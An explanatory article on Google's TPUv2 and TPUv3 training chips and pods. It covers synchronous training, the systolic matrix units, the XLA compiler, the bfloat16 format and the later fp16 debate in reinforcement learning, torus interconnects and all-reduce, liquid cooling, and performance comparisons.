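# Google TPU v2 and v3: the first TPUs for training and their pods

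## Why Google needed a machine for training, 2013–2015

TPUv2 and TPUv3 are the second and third generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for neural networks and runs in its own data centers. They were the first TPUs that could train a network; TPUv1 could only run networks already trained on other machines. Google put TPUv2 into service in 2017 and TPUv3 in 2018, and connected the chips into large machines called pods, with 256 chips in a TPUv2 pod and 1,024 in a TPUv3 pod.

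Google sometimes counts TPUs in cores rather than chips. The core is the smallest unit, and Google calls it a TensorCore (unrelated to Nvidia's Tensor Cores). Each chip has two cores, and each board has four chips. Google rents out one board as a "Cloud TPU" under the name v2-8 or v3-8, where the 8 is the number of cores. A pod is the full set of chips connected by Google's own high-speed links, and a slice is the part of a pod that one job uses.

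| | TPUv2 | TPUv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores per chip | 2 | 2 |
| Chips per board | 4 | 4 |
| Boards per pod | 64 | 256 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 |
| Cores per pod | 512 | 2,048 |

Confusion about TPUv2's speed usually comes from mistaking the figure for a four-chip board for that of a single chip. When Google announced TPUv2 in May 2017, Electronic Design's *A Year Later, Google Reveals Its Second Tensor Processing Unit* gave the new accelerator's speed as 180 teraflops (a teraflops is 10^12 floating-point operations per second), just after mentioning Nvidia's latest chip, at 120 trillion operations per second. The 180 teraflops is the combined speed of the board's four chips, while the Nvidia figure is for one chip. A single TPUv2 chip peaks at 46 teraflops, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective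 by Google engineers.

### One step of training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights and passes the result through a simple function. Training means searching for good weights, and inference means using the finished network. Training starts with random weights and repeats the same step many times.

The step opens with a forward pass: the network takes an example whose right answer is known, such as a labeled photograph, and computes its own answer. A loss function turns the difference between the two answers into a single number, the error. Backpropagation then works through the layers in reverse and finds, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Last comes the weight update, which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

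new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a group of examples, called a minibatch. Most networks need tens to hundreds of passes through the whole dataset.

Because the update uses an average, many chips can share the work. Each chip holds a full copy of the weights, takes its own part of the minibatch and computes the average gradient for that part. If the parts are of equal size, the average of these averages is exactly the gradient that a single chip would have computed for the whole minibatch. The chips combine their results with an all-reduce, an operation that sums a value across all chips and gives every chip the sum. For example, if four chips compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same weight, each of them holds 12 after the all-reduce, divides it by four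 and applies an update based on 3, so their copies of the weight remain equal. The chips repeat this for every weight in the network at every step.

### TPUv1 and what it left undone

Google built its first TPU because it was worried about the computing that inference would require. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a company history, traces the chip to a rough calculation that Google's researchers made when they began to consider offering speech recognition to all Google users. They estimated that demand for computing would outgrow the company's data centers. The TPUv1 project started in late 2013.

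TPUv1 was a card that plugged into an ordinary server as a coprocessor to its CPU. Its core was a grid of 256×256 multipliers that worked on 8-bit integers. Engineers convert a model's weights to this format after training, a process called quantization. Multiplying 8-bit integers can need about a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, which is why so many multipliers fitted on the chip. The weak point was its DDR3 memory, the standard server memory of the time, because most of its programs were limited by how fast it supplied data. Even so, in Google's own comparisons, Jouppi and colleagues put TPUv1's inference performance per watt at 30 times that of GPUs of the day and 80 times that of CPUs.

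Google could not simply use this design for training. *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, a talk by Norrie, Patil and colleagues on the TPU team at the 2020 Hot Chips conference, listed five ways in which training needs more than inference does.

Training takes far more computation than inference. The forward pass resembles inference, but it is less than a third of the work of a training step. Backpropagation needs the derivative of every operation in the network and multiplies by transposed copies of the weight tables, so the hardware must be able to transpose large tables quickly. Training also repeats this step many times. Cutress (2020), in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*, reported the speaker's rough figures of a billion operations for one inference and 10^18 to 10^21 for a training run.

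Training also needs more memory than inference, for a related reason. In inference, the chip can discard a layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it, and what little remains usually fits on the chip. In training, the weight update for a layer needs the input that layer received during the forward pass, so the machine must keep all these intermediate values until backpropagation uses them. They can take up ten times as much space as the weights, which was a serious problem for a chip already short of memory bandwidth.

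Training also required a different number format. Eight bits give 256 evenly spaced values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero. Inference can use such coarse steps because it never changes the weights. Training adds up a very large number of tiny changes that this format would lose, so TPUv2 would need floating-point numbers. Google chose its own 16-bit format, bfloat16, for the inputs to the multipliers.

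A training chip must also be more programmable, because researchers keep changing the way they train. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values inside a network and can shorten training by a factor of up to 14, appeared early in 2015, and the team had to accommodate it in the TPUv2 design they had already begun. Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's architects, had learned a similar lesson on TPUv1. In the conference talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024) recalls that he once proposed a hardwired unit for convolution, the main operation in image recognition, but the idea lasted only a day. Convolutions kept changing in size, and after a couple of years image recognition was only a small part of Google's workload. He concluded that giving up the last 10–20% of optimization is better than having a chip that is obsolete after a year.

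The remaining difference between training and inference, parallelization, shaped the machine's design the most. Inference requests are independent, so a company that gets twice as many can buy twice as many servers. A training run has to end with one consistent set of weights, so the chips working on it must exchange data at every step. Adding chips helps only if the links between them are fast enough.

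### The decision of late 2014

By late 2014, the TPUv1 design was finished and the chip was in fabrication. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, the team then realized that training had become the limiting factor in producing new models. Norrie and colleagues depicted the situation as a pipeline of data, training and serving, in which TPUv1 would soon bring serving up to the level Google wanted while training lagged behind.

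Jouppi recalls on a slide that people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. The next line reads "So we decided to build a training chip plus a supercomputer". In their retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues write that sceptics also worried that neural networks might change during the two to three years it takes to design, make and deploy a specialized chip. All of these accounts come from people who built the machine and were describing it after it had worked. They do not name the sceptics or say how seriously Google considered alternatives such as buying more GPUs.

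Google needed a supercomputer because training on a single chip would have been too slow for product development. Norrie and colleagues estimated that one TPUv2 chip would need 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models, and researchers have to train a model again to test a change. If the work were divided perfectly among 256 chips, the same runs would take between about six hours and a day and a half. TPUv2 did not exist in 2014, so the planners cannot have had these exact figures, but they could see roughly how large the problem was. The computation used in the largest training runs also grew about tenfold every year from 2012 to 2018. A faster accelerator card in the style of TPUv1 would have fallen behind within a year or two, whereas Google could expand a machine made of many chips by adding more of them.

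The team had little time for this. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*, which summarizes a later paper by the designers, reports that the team also had a limited number of engineers and a limited budget, and that it sorted its goals into two groups. Four things had to be outstanding: a quick build, high performance across many chips, support for new kinds of model and a reasonable cost. Everything else only had to work. Jouppi says the rule for the design was to invent no more than necessary. The team added matrix operations to a well-known type of processor for which compiler techniques already existed. For the network, it borrowed the torus, a grid whose rows and columns close into rings, from the Cray supercomputers of the 1990s. TPUv2 was in service about two and a half years after the decision.

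### Asynchronous and synchronous training

The plan for a supercomputer also differed from how most people then trained large networks. Google trained on CPUs and GPUs, and its largest runs used clusters of ordinary servers. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Monga, Devin and colleagues, 2012) describes the company's software for this, DistBelief, which could spread a network with billions of weights over tens of thousands of CPU cores.

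DistBelief divided the machines into parameter servers, which each stored part of the weights, and workers, which computed gradients. Each worker fetched the current weights, processed its own minibatch and sent the gradient to the servers, which applied it immediately. The worker then started again without waiting for the others. This asynchronous training suited shared clusters well because a slow machine did not hold up the rest.

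The drawback was stale gradients. While one worker computes a gradient, others change the weights, so the gradient applies to a version of the network that no longer exists. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016), a study mostly from the Google Brain research group, measured staleness as the number of updates between a worker's reading of the weights and the arrival of its gradient. With 40 workers training an 18-layer image-recognition network, the average was about 14.5 updates for the top layer and 39 for the bottom one. Staleness is greatest in the bottom layer because the forward pass reads it first and backpropagation reaches it last.

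Chen and colleagues measured how much harm this does by training a small network to recognize handwritten digits and deliberately feeding it old gradients. Its error rate was 0.36% with fresh gradients, 0.47% with gradients that were on average 20 updates old, and 0.79% at 50. Beyond about 15 updates, training also became unstable and some runs failed. Staleness rises with the number of workers, so adding machines to speed up asynchronous training also makes it work less well. The parameter servers limit it further, because all gradients and weights have to pass through their network connections.

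In synchronous training, all workers start a step with the same weights, and no worker begins the next step until the gradients have been combined. No gradient is stale, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed one large minibatch. But each step takes as long as its slowest worker. Chen and colleagues timed this on 100 GPU workers. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of the steps, but the last one did so in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Late workers, called stragglers, can result from failing hardware or from other jobs on the same machines. Stragglers delay more steps as the system grows. If each worker is late in one step out of a thousand, a step with 256 workers has a 23% chance of a delay, and one with 1,024 workers has a 64% chance.

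Chen and colleagues got around the problem by adding a few spare workers and ignoring the last gradients to arrive. Synchronous training of the image network then beat asynchronous training by about half a percentage point in accuracy. It finished 6 hours sooner with 106 workers and 18 hours sooner with 212, though 3 hours later with 53. On a second network, which generates images, asynchronous training with 8 or 16 workers gave a worse result than training with a single worker. These results are good evidence that stale gradients harm training at scale, but weaker evidence for the design of TPUv2, since the method depended on discarding late gradients and still used parameter servers. The paper also came out in 2016, when TPUv2 was well under way, so it cannot explain the 2014 decision. Google had chosen a fast network because training needed many chips, and the switch to synchronous training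 was partly a fortunate result of having that network.

A pod removes most causes of straggling. Its chips do not run other people's jobs at the same time, and they all run the same program on equal portions of data. They need no parameter servers, because the all-reduce passes the gradients directly from chip to chip.

The all-reduce itself still takes time, and in the simplest arrangement the multipliers are idle while it runs. For a network with 100 million weights and a 32-bit gradient for each, sending the gradients once over 10-gigabit Ethernet takes about a third of a second, which can easily be longer than the computation in the step. Jouppi says Google's own chip-to-chip link is 50 times as fast as Ethernet at a tenth of the cost. At that speed, the same transfer takes about 6 milliseconds.

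## The TPUv2 chip and bfloat16, 2015–2017

At Hot Chips, Norrie and colleagues showed, one change at a time, how TPUv1 became TPUv2. In TPUv1, data followed a fixed route. The matrix multiply unit (MXU), the grid of multipliers at the center of the chip, sent its sums to accumulators. An activation pipeline then applied the simple function that ends each layer, and a separate buffer held the results for the next multiplication. This was enough for inference, where every layer goes through the same sequence, but training also needs other operations in other orders.

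The team first merged the separate buffers into a single vector memory. It then replaced the activation pipeline with a programmable vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once and can compute any function a researcher devises. The MXU became an attachment to the vector unit, which sends it numbers and collects the results. External memory, which had fed weights straight into the MXU in TPUv1, now connects to the vector memory, so the core can write results back as easily as it reads weights. The team also replaced the DDR3 memory with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, and added links to other TPUs.

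HBM gave each chip 16 gigabytes of memory and 700 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. In 2020, Google's engineers put the gain in bandwidth over TPUv1 at 20 times, while Jouppi and colleagues put it at 30 times.

The chip has two copies of this core. Long wires have become slow relative to transistors, so one very large core would have lost time moving signals across the chip. The team stopped at two because efficient programs are easier to generate for two large cores than for many small ones.

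### One matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, so that its weights form a 128×128 table, and each core processes 1,024 examples. The multiplication then takes four steps:

1. The core starts a background transfer that copies the weights and the examples from HBM to the vector memory. When the transfer finishes, it sets a flag, and any instruction that needs the data waits for that flag.
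2. The vector unit pushes the weights into the MXU, where each of the 128×128 cells holds one weight. The MXU can transpose the table on the way in, as backpropagation requires.
3. The vector unit streams the examples through the grid. Each cell multiplies its weight by the input passing through, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell before it and hands the new sum on. If two cells in a column hold the weights 4 and 5 and receive the inputs 2 and 3, the first passes on 8 and the second passes on 8 + 15 = 23. The sum that leaves the last cell is one output of the layer.
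4. The vector unit collects the outputs, applies the activation function and stores the results in the vector memory. Another transfer can copy them to HBM.

A grid that works this way is called a systolic array. Its advantage is that the core reads each input once and uses it 128 times, and uses each weight 1,024 times. A CPU, by contrast, spends most of a multiplication's energy on fetching numbers and on control.

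A single 322-bit instruction can keep all of these units busy. It has room for eight operations in the same clock cycle: two on single numbers such as loop counters, two on vectors, a load and a store, and two that move data into and out of the MXU or the transpose unit. The MXU can therefore process one group of examples while the vector unit works on the results of the previous group.

The MXU also determines the chip's peak speed. Each of its 16,384 cells does a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, which makes 32,768 operations. With two cores and a clock of 700 MHz, this gives

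128 × 128 × 2 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 46 × 10^12 operations per second,

or 46 teraflops.

At 46 teraflops and 700 gigabytes per second, the chip can perform about 66 operations for each byte it reads from HBM. A four-byte weight must therefore be used in about 260 operations, or 130 examples at two operations each, before the multipliers limit speed more than the memory does. This is why TPUs need large minibatches.

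### The compiler

TPUv2 has no caches, even for instructions. CPUs use caches to keep recently used data close to the processor automatically, but on TPUv2, Google's compiler, XLA, plans every transfer in advance. It can do this because a neural network is a graph of operations on tables whose sizes are known before the program starts. Omitting caches made the hardware simpler and its timing predictable, but a badly planned program would leave the multipliers idle.

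XLA takes in models written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and splits large matrices into pieces that fit the MXU. It builds TensorFlow's thousands of kinds of operation from 96 basic ones. For example, it uses one form of convolution to build TensorFlow's nine.

XLA's most valuable optimization is fusion, which combines a matrix multiplication with the activation function that follows it so that the intermediate values never leave the core. Without fusion, the chip would write the result of the multiplication to memory and read it back to apply the activation function. In Google's tests on TPUv2, programs compiled with XLA ran 1.8 to 6.3 times as fast with fusion as without it, which shows how much the chip's performance depends on its compiler.

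XLA was also new and still improving. Google calculated that TPUs sped up by a median of 2.1 times on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training, between November 2018 and May 2019, compared with 1.3 times for GPUs, whose software was more mature.

### The size of the multiplier grid

TPUv1 had one grid of 256×256 multipliers. A grid's number of multipliers grows with its area, while its number of connections grows with the length of its edge, so a larger grid does more multiplications for each value it receives. But a small matrix leaves much of a large grid unused. A 100×100 matrix fills 61% of a 128×128 grid but only 15% of a 256×256 one.

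Google's engineers simulated image-recognition networks on three arrangements with the same total number of multipliers:

| | One 256×256 | Four 128×128 | Sixteen 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of multipliers in use | 22–30% | 37–48% | 38–52% |
| Operations per value received (relative) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chip area | about the same as four 128×128 | about the same as one 256×256 | larger |

Going from 256 to 128 raised utilization by a factor of 1.6 and added almost no area. Going down to 64 would have raised utilization very little further, and the wiring around the grids, rather than the multipliers, would have determined their size. The chosen design still left more than half of the multipliers idle on these networks. TPUv2 has only two such grids, one per core; TPUv3 has the four that the engineers simulated.

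### Batch normalization changes the design

Partway through the design, the team had to accommodate batch normalization, which shifts and rescales a group of values so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. For example, it turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The MXU is little help with batch normalization because the work is mainly additions and multiplications on individual values. The vector unit performs these operations, and at that point it handled 128 values at a time. The team added a second dimension to the unit so that it could handle 128×8 values, and added an instruction for the inverse square root, which is needed to divide by the standard deviation.

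The vector unit has two arithmetic units for each value, so the change raised its capacity from 256 to 2,048 operations per cycle. This reduced the ratio of MXU operations to vector operations per cycle from 128 to 16. TPUv1's fixed activation pipeline would have been much harder to adapt.

### How bfloat16 works

A floating-point number resembles scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after the leading 1. The number 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2^−3. In bfloat16, its sign bit is 0, its exponent bits are 01111100 (−3, stored with 127 added), and its mantissa bits are 0100000 (the 0.25 after the leading 1). More exponent bits give a wider range of values, and more mantissa bits give finer steps between them.

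| | fp32 | fp16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10^38 | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Smallest value at full precision | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 1.2 × 10^−38 |
| Next value above 1 | 1.0000001 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

Google used bfloat16 in software before building it into a chip. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), by a team at Intel, traces the format to DistBelief and TensorFlow, which used it to reduce the data that machines sent each other during training. According to Jouppi, the software kept the top 16 bits of each fp32 number and dropped the rest. The name is short for "Brain Floating Point", after the Google Brain research group.

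TPUv2 improved on this by rounding to the nearest value. Dropping bits turns 1.007 into 1, while rounding gives 1.0078. Dropping bits moves numbers toward zero, so the errors add up, whereas rounding errors go in both directions and tend to cancel.

The team tested which parts of the arithmetic could use 16 bits. The inputs to the multipliers could lose 16 of their 23 mantissa bits without harming accuracy, but fp16's narrow range made some computations fail. The sums had to stay in fp32. The MXU therefore multiplies bfloat16 numbers, keeps every bit of each product and adds the products in fp32. Jouppi considers compatibility the format's most important benefit, because a model could train on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs and give the same results.

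Bfloat16 also allows smaller multipliers. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, which is the mantissa plus the leading 1. Bfloat16 has 8 such digits and fp16 has 11, so a bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size of an fp16 one (8² / 11² = 64 / 121 ≈ 0.5). It is about an eighth of the size of an fp32 multiplier, according to Wang and Kanwar's *BFloat16* (2019), an article for Google's cloud customers. These ratios apply only to the multipliers, and the MXUs that contain them are not a large part of the chip.

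### What each format loses

A gradient of 10^−9 rounds to zero in fp16 and so leaves the weight unchanged, because the smallest positive number fp16 can represent, even at reduced precision, is about 6 × 10^−8. bfloat16 stores the same gradient as 9.97 × 10^−10, an error of 0.3%.

Programmers can preserve the gradient in fp16 with loss scaling, which bfloat16 makes unnecessary. They multiply the loss by a large factor before backpropagation, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and then divide the gradients by it before the weight update. With a factor of 65,536, the gradient becomes 6.6 × 10^−5, which fp16 can represent at full precision. But a gradient of 2 in the same network would become 131,072, which is above fp16's maximum. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during training. It raises the factor after a period without overflows, and after an overflow it lowers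 the factor and skips the update. All the chips have to use the same factor at every step.

Bfloat16's weakness is that it can lose a small number when adding it to a much larger one. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, so 1 + 0.001 rounds back to 1, and adding 0.001 a thousand times still gives 1 instead of 2. In fp16, where the values are 0.00098 apart, the first addition gives 1.00098 and a thousand additions give about 1.98.

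Training consists of this kind of addition, so the MXU adds in fp32. Wang and Kanwar recommend also keeping weights and gradients in fp32 and converting only the activations, the values that pass between layers, to bfloat16. This halves the memory the activations use and the time needed to move them. Optimizing Google's reference models this way made them 4% to 47% faster, with an average of 14%.

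### Adoption

Other chipmakers soon adopted bfloat16. Intel built it into its server processors in 2020, and TensorFlow's *Accelerating AI performance on 3rd Gen Intel® Xeon® Scalable processors* (2020) reported up to 1.7 to 1.9 times the speed of fp32 with no loss of accuracy. But the fp32 figure comes from the previous generation of processors, so the format may not account for all of the speedup. WikiChip lists Arm and Power among the other instruction sets that support it. Nvidia added it with its Ampere GPUs, and the format became the usual choice for training large language models.

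Jouppi and colleagues describe TPUv2 as the first neural-network accelerator to depart from the standard floating-point formats. They add that many of the narrower formats that followed also favor range over precision.

### The case for fp16 in reinforcement learning

The strongest challenge to bfloat16 came in 2025 and concerns a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. For speed, most systems use one program to generate the answers and another to compute the gradients. Both hold the same weights and should assign the same probability to every word, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the results differ. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, while adding 0.003 to itself first and then to 1 gives 1.0078.

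In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that these differences make training collapse and that fp16 nearly eliminates them. They had a model with 1.5 billion weights try each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound training method should bring such a model close to 100% accuracy on these problems. With bfloat16, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. The only correction that prevented a collapse reached 95%, while fp16 reached 99%. Over whole answers, the mismatch between the two programs was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

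Later work confirmed that fp16 reduces the mismatch but disagreed about how much this matters. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, found that fp16 made the mismatch 7.7 times smaller on a model with 4 billion weights. Training progressed faster at first with fp16, but the final rewards were almost equal. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that training collapsed with fp16 much as it did with bfloat16. Lowering the learning rate during training prevented the collapse in both formats, and the paper concluded that the mismatch is partly a symptom of unstable training.

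In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) used the same model and 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. They found that training in bfloat16 collapsed only when a particular compiler optimization was active in the program that generated the answers. Turning the optimization off slowed each step by less than 2%. They used eight times as many answers per round as Qi and colleagues, so they did not repeat the experiment exactly, but their result shows that bfloat16 need not cause a collapse.

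Even so, the model learned more slowly in bfloat16 than in fp16, even after Nazemi and colleagues made the two programs agree to the last bit. The cause is the same rounding that loses the 0.001 when it is added to 1 in bfloat16. The system keeps its main copy of the weights in fp32 but rounds them to 16 bits to run the model. A typical weight in this model was 0.025, and each update changed it by about 0.000001. In bfloat16, the rounded weight changes only after the updates add up to 0.000061, which takes about 60 updates in the same direction. In fp16 it takes about 8. After four updates, 1.16% of the rounded weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21% in fp16.

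Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, independently found the same effect. In their tests, the model that generated the answers lagged 50 to 150 updates behind the fp32 weights.

Both teams kept bfloat16 but switched to stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighboring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. A weight a quarter of the way up to the next value rounds up a quarter of the time, and this preserves small updates on average. With stochastic rounding, models in the Nvidia tests learned as fast in bfloat16 as in fp16. Gao and Gao, who also computed the gradients on the rounded weights, gained an average of 6.1 percentage points over 25 pairs of runs.

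Switching to fp16 would also bring back the problems caused by its narrow range. When Nazemi and colleagues tried fp16 on a model with 397 billion weights, values overflowed frequently, even with a loss-scaling factor of only 1,024.

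## The pods and TPUv3, 2017–2020

Google arranged the 256 chips of a TPUv2 pod in a 16×16 grid. Each chip has four ports for ICI (Inter-Core Interconnect), Google's own link between TPUs, that connect it to its neighbors above, below, left and right. Cables also join the ends of every row and column into a ring, which makes the grid a torus. This cuts the longest path between two chips from 30 links to 16.

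Each link carries 496 gigabits per second in each direction. A router on every chip forwards the traffic, so the pod needs no separate switches. ICI occupies only 13% of the chip. Cutress reported that when asked about this choice at Hot Chips, the speaker said tori and switches are both valid, but Google had been glad not to have to build or manage a switch.

Programs use ICI much as they use HBM. The core starts a background transfer and specifies the receiving chip's number. A chip can write to another chip's memory but cannot read from it, a restriction that Jouppi and colleagues say keeps the hardware simple. Training examples instead travel from storage over the ordinary data center network to host servers, which pass them to the TPU boards.

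### All-reduce on a torus

The torus suits the all-reduce because the chips can add along one direction and then along the other. Suppose four chips form a square, with gradients of 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 6 in the bottom row. Adding along the columns gives 4 and 8. Adding these along the rows gives 12, the sum that every chip needs.

A real gradient has millions of values, so the chips also share out the adding:

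1. Each chip divides its gradient into 16 parts. The chips in a column pass parts around their ring, and each chip adds its own values to a part before sending it on. After 15 moves, every chip holds one part, summed over its column.
2. Each chip divides that part into 16 smaller pieces, and the chips in a row do the same with these. After 15 more moves, every chip holds 1/256 of the gradient, summed over the whole pod.
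3. The chips pass the finished sums back along the rows and then the columns until every chip has all of them.

This takes 60 moves, compared with 510 for a single ring through all 256 chips. Each chip sends about twice the size of the gradient in total, which hardly changes as the pod grows. For the network with 100 million weights and 32-bit gradients, each chip sends 6.4 gigabits, which takes about 3 milliseconds if all four links are busy.

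### Bisection bandwidth

Engineers often judge a network by its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. A cut down the middle of the torus crosses each of the 16 rows twice, because every row is a ring. The bisection bandwidth is therefore

32 links × 496 gigabits per second ≈ 15.9 terabits per second.

Google's engineers compared the torus's bisection bandwidth with that of a cluster in which 64 servers, each with four accelerators, share an InfiniBand switch with 64 ports of 100 gigabits per second. They calculated at most 6.4 terabits per second for the cluster, which gives the torus an advantage of 2.5 times. That figure counts all 64 ports, but each half of the cluster has only 32 servers and can send the other half at most 3.2 terabits per second, so the advantage is about five times. Each server in the comparison also has only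 one network card for its four accelerators, and a cluster with more cards would have more bandwidth.

The pod's peak speed is 11.5 petaflops (a petaflops is 1,000 teraflops), which is 64 boards at 180 teraflops each.

### TPUv3

TPUv3 followed a year later as a limited revision. Jouppi says most of the team was still getting TPUv2 to work, which left little time to change the logic. Norrie and colleagues called the chip "The Anti-Second System", after an old warning that engineers tend to put too many features into the successor to a successful machine.

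The team kept the 16-nanometer manufacturing process and gave each core a second MXU. Tuning the pipelines raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz. Memory bandwidth and link bandwidth rose by about 30%, and HBM capacity doubled. The chip grew by only 6%, partly because the engineers now knew which blocks were hard to place and could lay them out more tightly. Four MXUs at the new clock give

128 × 128 × 2 × 4 × 940,000,000 ≈ 123 × 10^12 operations per second.

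| | TPUv2 | TPUv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 700 MHz | 940 MHz |
| MXUs per core | 1 | 2 |
| Peak speed per chip | 46 teraflops | 123 teraflops |
| HBM per chip | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 700 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Design power per chip | 280 W | 450 W |
| Cooling | air | liquid |
| Pod layout | 16×16 | 32×32 |
| Racks per pod | 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed per pod | 11.5 petaflops | 126 petaflops |

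TPUv3 has 2.7 times the peak speed of TPUv2 but only 1.3 times the memory bandwidth, so it has to do about 137 operations for each byte it reads from HBM to keep its multipliers busy, up from 66. Its larger memory helps because it can hold larger minibatches.

The 1,024-chip pod also needed longer cables. Most links in a pod are copper, either on the board or in short cables, but TPUv3 uses optical cables for the wrap-around links, which run from one end of the machine to the other. Because the wiring was fixed, a job on 128 chips needed 128 free chips next to each other, and Google could not use a TPUv3 pod at all until it had installed and tested every chip and cable. TPUv4 solved both problems with optical switches between racks.

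Google's figures for the speed of TPUv3's links differ. At Hot Chips, Cutress noted 650 gigabytes per second, which must mean 650 gigabits, or about 81 gigabytes. Jouppi and colleagues give 70 gigabytes per second per link and a bisection bandwidth of 4.5 terabytes per second for the pod. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *TPU v3*, gives the pod's bisection bandwidth as 6.4 terabytes per second. By any of these figures, TPUv3 has less bisection bandwidth per chip than TPUv2, because a 32×32 torus has four times as many chips as a 16×16 one but only twice as many links across the middle.

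### Liquid cooling and power

TPUv2 was air-cooled because it used less power than TPUv3 and because air cooling got it into service sooner. Google had been experimenting with liquid cooling since 2014, and TPUv3 was the first TPU to use it. Padilla and Iyengar (2025) describe the system in *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling*. A copper plate with fine channels sits on each chip, and pumps push water through the plates. The warm water flows to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water supply. On a TPUv3 board the water runs through the plates one after another, so the last chip gets the warmest water, and the engineers had to design the loop around that chip.

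Liquid cooling let each TPUv3 chip use 1.6 times as much power as a TPUv2 chip and let Google fit twice as many chips in a rack. The pumps use less than 5% of the power fans would need to remove the same heat.

The 280 and 450 watts in the table are design power, which the cooling and power supplies must be able to handle. Actual consumption is much lower. Google Cloud lists a measured minimum of 123 watts for a TPUv3 chip, a mean of 220 and a maximum of 262. Jouppi and Swing (2023) explain a similar gap in TPUv4 by saying that spare power and cooling cost Google less than chips that slow down and miss their performance targets. The same reasoning probably applies to TPUv3.

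TPUv3's peak speed is 0.27 teraflops per watt of design power but 0.56 per watt of mean measured power, so claims about efficiency depend on the power figure. Jouppi and colleagues use design power to calculate that a TPUv3 pod delivers 1.8 times the peak performance per watt of a TPUv2 pod.

### The Hot Chips talk of August 2020

Google explained much of this design in public only when Norrie and colleagues gave their talk, three years after TPUv2 entered service. They described a "lean team" without giving its size. They also went back over the team's goals, five in all with performance and scale counted separately, and named the choices they believed had achieved each one:

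| Goal | What the team credited |
|---|---|
| Build it quickly | Simple hardware that software can predict; willingness to make tradeoffs |
| High performance | Dense bfloat16 multipliers, HBM, the XLA compiler |
| Performance at scale | Designing the whole system first; links that programs use like memory |
| New workloads without special effort | Large, flexible cores, XLA, HBM capacity |
| Cost-effectiveness | Efficient MXUs, simplicity, performance for the price |

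The team considered all five goals met. In the written version that The Next Platform summarizes, the team admitted that the chip layout was "unstylish" but concluded that "we got our money's worth in performance".

Google's workload supports the claim about new kinds of model. The Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017, too late to influence TPUv2's design. Fifteen months later, it made up 21% of Google's production workload, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

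In *Google TPUv3 Discussed at Hot Chips 32* (2020), ServeTheHome complained that the talk left out many details even though Google had announced TPUv3 two years earlier, and said Nvidia was more open about its products. It also noted that Nvidia's large clusters resembled the pods more than many people thought, because they also connect accelerators over dedicated networks.

The talk left out the SparseCores, which were already in TPUv2. These are separate processors for embeddings, large tables that store a list of numbers for each word, product or other item. Google first disclosed them in its 2023 paper on TPUv4. When a listener at Hot Chips asked how TPUs handled 100 gigabytes of embeddings, the speaker said that Google divided the tables among the chips, which communicated over ICI. Another listener asked whether the chip had special features for models that use embeddings. By Cutress's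 account, the speaker mentioned only "various techniques".

### Comparing single chips

The team wondered whether the second MXU would sit idle while the chip waited for memory. A program limited by memory should run about 1.35 times as fast on TPUv3 as on TPUv2, and one limited by multiplication 2.7 times as fast. Google's engineers tested five MLPerf benchmarks and six of the company's production models, and the average speedup was 1.8 in both groups. The speedup was only 1.4 for one production model and between 1.6 and 2.3 for all the other programs.

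An average speedup of 1.8 suggests that multiplication and memory both limited performance. If a program took 100 seconds on TPUv2, half of it limited by multiplication and half by memory, those halves would take about 18.5 and 37 seconds on TPUv3, making the program 1.8 times as fast. The second MXU was worth the small area it took up, but users gained less than the increase in the chip's peak speed.

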